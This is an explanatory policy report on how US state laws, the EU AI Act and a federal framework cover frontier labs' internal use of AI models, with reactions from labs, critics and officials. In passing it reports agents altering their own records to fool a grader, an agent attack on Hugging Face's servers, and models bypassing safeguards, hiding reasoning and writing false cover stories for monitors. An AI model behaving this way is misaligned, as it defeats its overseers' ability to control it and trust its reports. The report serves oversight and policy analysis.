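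AI companies and data centre operators would need to agree in advance how to pause particular research jobs so that they could shut down a dangerous experiment. A data centre runs many jobs at once, and its operator may not be able to tell which ones are automated AI research. The company can tell, but its controls may fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September. Regular drills would help. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor had raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch".

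The boldest proposal in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is for a regulator to cap how much a lab's models can improve in a given period, with an evaluator measuring the improvement. GovAI's summary of the paper calls this a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. If the regulator used METR's measure of task length, which has recently doubled about every three months, or grown 16-fold a year, a cap of fourfold a year would lengthen the doubling time to six months.

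Current measurements aren't good enough to enforce such a cap. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method of analysis, so a lab could be under the cap by one method and far over it by another. A lab may also discover only after training that a model exceeds the cap, and the rule would have to specify what happens then. If the rule banned release but allowed internal use, it would encourage the secrecy it was meant to reduce.

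The authors acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who were split over whether regulators should set "red lines", though almost all favoured transparency.

The remaining proposals have less to do with internal models. Governments could offer tax incentives, prizes or computing power to encourage safety research and useful applications. They could share incident reports with other countries, run war games, and prepare both agreements to slow AI development and the tools to check compliance. To prepare society, they could write emergency plans, pay for better medical defences against biological attacks, and make sure their own AI systems obey the law.

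### California's SB 53

According to the paper, existing reporting rules either cover internal research inadequately or don't specify what to report. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the second problem more than the first. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

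A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from models that get around oversight. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that the law doesn't define "extensively".

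The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The office gets only the summary, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for it to check the contents. The developer has to provide a more detailed report on a model only when it makes that model available to a third party, so it never has to provide one for a model that stays inside the company.

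SB 53's main strength is that a large developer must follow its own framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In July, Nolan described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, but if OpenAI also relies on it to comply with SB 53, the company could be penalized for breaking it. This is an improvement, but it gives developers a reason to make vague promises instead of precise ones. The penalty for each violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that faces it.

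Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which is narrowly defined. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. It injured nobody and caused no known damage on the scale of $1 billion, so it could only fall under the fourth kind. OpenAI's agents altered their own records to fool a grader, and the exception for tests of deception may not apply because they were being tested on hacking. But OpenAI could argue that altering the records didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The reporting law needs a broader definition because the current one might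 not cover the year's best-known AI incident.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft of the law would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. The final law does not require these audits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version replaced much of the original text with language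 similar to California's.

The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, therefore has the same computing threshold, undefined "extensively" and narrow definition of an incident. But it is stricter in other ways. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk and must get the state's agreement for any alternative to quarterly summaries. It must report an incident within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Unlike California's law, the act has no special protections for whistleblowers, and it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

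Large developers must also register with the state and pay for the office that oversees them. Registration opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules and could do a lot of good by defining "extensively". A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027.

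### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The argument that it does is that the Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can include doing so for their own use. A coding agent is plausibly such a system because it combines a model with tools. The Act may also apply to a company outside Europe if people in the EU use its system's output.

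The argument that the EU AI Act doesn't cover internal use relies on two exceptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A lab could argue that using an agent to help build the next model counts as research and development of this kind. Kwon and Casper consider the first exception narrow, and a model that also helps the sales team would be hard to describe as "solely" for research. An agent used only for AI research is a harder case, and the one Chan and his coauthors worry about most.

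Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But Kwon and Casper found that it requires a detailed report on a model only when the model goes on the market. For an internal model, the main document is the company's general safety framework. Companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which may include the period before release.

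The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, so regulators have had little time to settle any of these points.

### The federal testing framework

Around the end of July 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary system for testing models before release, under a June executive order, and chose not to publish the rules. The news site Transformer pieced together an outline from press reports in *A secret AI framework won't work*. The framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but does not clearly define either term. Companies are "encouraged" to wait until a model is as close as possible to public release before sharing it with the government. Once they share it, their employees can no longer use it.

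John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, pointed out that this could push companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally. A lab produces many versions of a model, and the last usually has the most safety training. If employees can't use that version while the government tests it, they will probably use the one before it, which has more faults. A lab could avoid the interruption by sharing the model as late as possible, but then the government would have less time to find problems.

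How much this matters depends on how long the tests take and how much the versions differ. Using a nearly identical model for a week would do little harm. But versions can differ a lot. OpenAI trained its long-running model further after it had misbehaved, and a ban on using the improved version might have sent staff back to the faulty one. The government may have a good reason for the ban, but outsiders can't judge it while the framework is secret. Letting staff keep using the submitted version, with monitoring on, would remove the incentive.

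A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, wouldn't fill the gap in rules on internal use. Kwon and Casper found that its penalties apply only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

### Three months with the classifiers off

Suppose a lab in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Paris, has more than $500 million in revenue and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. From January to March 2027, staff in all three offices use the model for coding and research with its classifiers off. The company has no plans to release the model, and nothing goes wrong.

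As far as outsiders can tell, none of the four sets of rules clearly forbids this.

| Rules | What the company must do | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow its published framework; review safeguards if internal use is extensive; send the state summaries of its risk assessments | What counts as "extensive"; whether a summary must mention the classifiers |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework; register and pay its share of costs | The same, plus how much use in New York brings a model under the act |
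| EU AI Act and code | Keep to its safety framework if it has signed the code; possibly more for the Paris office | Whether internal use counts at all; whether the research exceptions apply |
| Federal framework | Nothing, unless it shares the model with the government; staff must then stop using it | Most of it, because the text is secret |

Under the state laws, the outcome depends mainly on what the company has promised. If it has committed in its framework to running classifiers on all internal work, it has broken both laws. If it has promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it can argue that monitoring was enough. A company that publicly claimed to use classifiers everywhere could also be liable for a misleading statement, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

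Whether the state laws apply also depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. If the company had used 8 × 10^25 operations, neither law would treat the model as a frontier model, and the duties described above would not apply. This gap already matters in practice. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Both laws count later fine-tuning towards the total, but they don't specify whether to count the computing power that another model used to produce the training data.

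If contractors use the model too, the company may have made it available to a "third party", which would count as deployment and require a public report. But the laws make an exception for third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and contractors may or may not fit that description.

The state would probably learn about the classifiers only from the company or an employee. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed the problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a safety researcher would need reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. If nothing has gone wrong and the framework is vague, there may be no such danger or violation.

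### Objections to regulating internal use

The simplest objection is that evaluations delay useful work and monitoring takes computing power. If AI can speed up medical research, slower progress would also hurt people. The existing laws limit the burden by placing their main duties on large companies. Labs already collect much of the information that a regulator would want, so reporting which safeguards are on would add very little work. A speed limit would be a far greater burden, and its supporters need much better evidence than a forecast based on uncertain estimates of r.

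A related objection is that detailed rules go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws from a conservative-leaning think tank, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. For example, some leading models fell below the 10^26 threshold within about a year of California's adopting it. SB 53 tells a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, beginning by January 2027. But transparency laws need thresholds too, and the better remedy is to base them on what a model can do, or on how much of a lab's research it performs. Such tests would be harder to apply but would probably last longer.

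Companies also worry that reports on internal models could expose trade secrets or weak defences. California and New York restrict access to these reports within the government and exempt them from public records laws. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports securely among states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

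These protections mostly address the companies' objection, but they leave the public with very little information. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies, and New York will follow in 2028. Neither law requires the state to publish anything about the risk assessments for internal models. Both states could release basic facts, such as how many companies run internal models without monitoring, and still protect every company's secrets.

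The politically strongest objection to American rules is that they would help China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, although he also argued that labs must now slow down. The objection is weaker against rules that would barely slow a lab down relative to Chinese rivals, such as having to tell a regulator whether its monitors are on.

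Some rules could protect an American lead. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's argument that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligent system during an intelligence explosion, and American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. On this view, isolated networks and protection against theft would help the US compete with China.

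This reply doesn't work for a speed limit that binds only American companies, because foreign rivals could catch up while those companies waited. Chan and his coauthors would address that with international agreements, backed by tools for checking that each side complies. They list those tools among the things governments still need to prepare, so for now a country that slowed its own labs would largely have to trust its rivals to do the same.

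## How the labs, critics and officials responded

Chan and Manning's briefing drew very little public response. The paper they had published the day before attracted much more, partly because some of its authors are famous.

### The briefing

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have responded to Chan or Manning by name, and neither man appears to have followed up in public. Gioino wrote that both companies "have acknowledged the gap", but she was referring to what they had admitted over the summer about their own tests, not to any reply to Chan.

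The response had been very different three weeks earlier, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. His allegations spread rapidly on X. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 10 September that lawmakers were calling for new rules, including some who are seldom forceful in debates about AI.

The difference probably has little to do with the merits of the two warnings. Coxon had worked at both companies and warned about human extinction, while Chan drew a hedged conclusion from incidents the press had already covered. But Chan's claim was much easier to check, because a company could publish a list of the monitors it runs.

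### The paper

Olson and Stan covered the paper on the day it came out, and reports followed in South Korea and China. Most of the coverage conveyed the uncertainty fairly. Olson wrote that the authors consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, and Stan described the extrapolations to 2028 as tentative. 董 was more effusive in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, calling the paper the most systematic and weighty formal study of the subject so far. That praise is generous, because the paper takes its most important estimate, the returns to research effort, from Ho and Whitfill.

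Some coverage connected the paper to problems the labs already had. Stan mentioned that it cites the Hugging Face attack. Olson noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. As far as anyone knows, most of these caused no real-world harm, and the total depends heavily on what counts as problematic. Still, the famous break-ins appear to be a tiny fraction of the incidents that monitoring has to catch.

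According to 董, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. The paper's list of authors supports his claim. He did not say that most researchers believe this, though, and Field and colleagues had found them divided.

Most of the paper's named supporters were its own authors. One of them, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, had already written in early September that racing forward no matter what "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

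Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the paper, and the sceptics who wrote that autumn addressed the general idea of an intelligence explosion. In a guest post on Noah Smith's economics blog, published the day before the paper, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion is not imminent (Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). He may disagree with Chan and Manning less than it appears, since they claim only that an explosion is likely enough to prepare for. Someone who thinks it improbable in the next few years could still want labs to report how much of their research they have automated.

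Smith raised a different doubt in November. He wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about whether AI would soon improve itself and whether to slow it down first, and that he had become more sceptical that this was the right argument to have (Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). This is a reasonable complaint about the paper but not the briefing, where Chan and Manning talked mostly about agents that had already attacked real companies.

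The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A reader who uses AI at work every day told him that he saw no sign of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed. He has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and he thinks it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all office work. The reader's experience is weak evidence about frontier labs, which have better models and work unusually well suited to AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's 26% applies to other employers.

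Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes a middle position. He thinks people who expect superintelligence soon shouldn't be dismissed, because many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. But he separates their view of where AI is heading from their view of how fast and how far it will go. The same distinction is useful for the paper, because its evidence of automation is much stronger than its evidence for a tenfold speed-up.

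### The charge of self-interest

On 27 September the Associated Press asked what AI companies had to gain by calling their own products dangerous. In a story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), it pointed to the American midterm elections and to the money that the labs and their investors stood to make from stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The story came out a day before the paper, but readers could easily extend the suspicion to the paper because it has authors from Anthropic and OpenAI.

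In the AP story published by Hürriyet Daily News as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, argued that large labs can block smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers. He called this a "moat" and expected it to make the leading companies a lot of money.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a related charge in July about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He and other critics warned that safety rules for these models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Dario Amodei answers that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent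 misuse. He is right about that, and restrictions on such models would also benefit his company.

The labs' behaviour has encouraged the suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* described two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control it, released their most powerful models to date and filed confidentially to go public.

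A safety rule protects large companies from competition if it costs small companies more relative to their size. Most of the paper's strictest proposals would do the opposite, because they would apply only to companies at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to admit auditors they couldn't dismiss, while a start-up might have no new duties. The labs' self-interest is easier to see in that autumn's negotiations over outside evaluators, when the labs reportedly sought control over what the evaluators could publish.

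An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That counts against the idea that it raised the danger only because an election and a stock market listing were near, but it could have wanted regulation all that time as protection from competitors. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, although OpenAI was responding to an escape and would have been embarrassed if it had continued training.

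Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings conveniently distract people. She told the AP that the companies are more comfortable talking about unproven future threats than about hacking incidents, mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres or the military systems that already use AI to kill people. Her criticism fits some of the chief executives' speeches but not the briefing, which was mostly about one of the subjects she considers neglected.

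### The officials and Jensen Huang

Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. He also attacked Anthropic, according to Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026). Sacks attributed the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier labs use, called the worries "made up".

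These critics have interests of their own. A slowdown could cost Nvidia many sales, and AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, for which any president would like credit. Martindale adds that Chinese authorities had also dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. This does not fit well with Trump's theory, since a government that expected to profit from American fears would have had a reason to encourage them. The administration has also been inconsistent, since the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was evaluating some of the companies' models while Trump was dismissing the risks.

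Trump, Sacks and Huang objected to talk of catastrophe or to calls for a slowdown before the briefing. Their objections do little to weaken Chan's claim about missing safeguards. Hugging Face itself announced the attack on its servers, so the labs can't have invented it to impress voters or investors.

The labs argued that they couldn't safely slow down alone. Axios reported that the labs' leaders wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and that the industry needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate it.

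### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Two developments in late November are relevant to what happens inside the labs, though there is no sign that the September briefing influenced either.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

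Her sources gave two technical reasons for concern. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models have also shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people and programs that monitor them. If this is common, a lab could monitor all its internal work and still miss the worst behaviour. Chan complained that safeguards had not been deployed. A lab can fix that by deploying them, but it has no such simple remedy for a model that can fool its monitors.

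Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and that many independent accounts are probably right about the general mood. But Mills names none of them, and outsiders can't tell how many work on safety, have used the models or even work at the companies. "Many employees" could be a tenth of the staff or more than half. The article's headline, that the models are "too powerful to ever release", is also stronger than the views of the sources who consider the problem fixable.

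Nobody disputes that the unreleased models are powerful. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Some of the labs' leaders have expressed similar fears under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

According to Mills, people at the companies and elsewhere in the field have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would protect the public from misuse but would not stop an agent from attacking the lab's own network or tampering with the next model. Outsiders would also know less about the most capable systems. GovAI's summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that a decisive lead in AI could severely erode the checks on companies and governments.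 A company that kept its best models to itself could hide such a lead more easily.

Anthropic seems to agree with the principle behind Chan's warning. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. The spokesperson did not specify which safeguards Anthropic's internal models have. Although the comment was a reply to someone else's question, it is the closest any frontier lab has come to answering Chan publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

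### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay of this kind to Mills. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime.

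The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods while they wait and its rivals haven't stopped. But the estimate leaves out the delay's other purposes, such as six weeks of work on security, which could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

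Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is a sensible precaution for the public, but it may lengthen the time that new models are used only inside the company, where Anthropic's own safeguards matter most.

A third measure in the essay more directly addresses Chan's complaint that internal models may not have gone through much safety testing. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. That is about as long as the 10 business days METR had to assess Mythos 5.1, so outside evaluators could carry out a similar assessment before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor. However, the rule applies only to capabilities research, and Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes.
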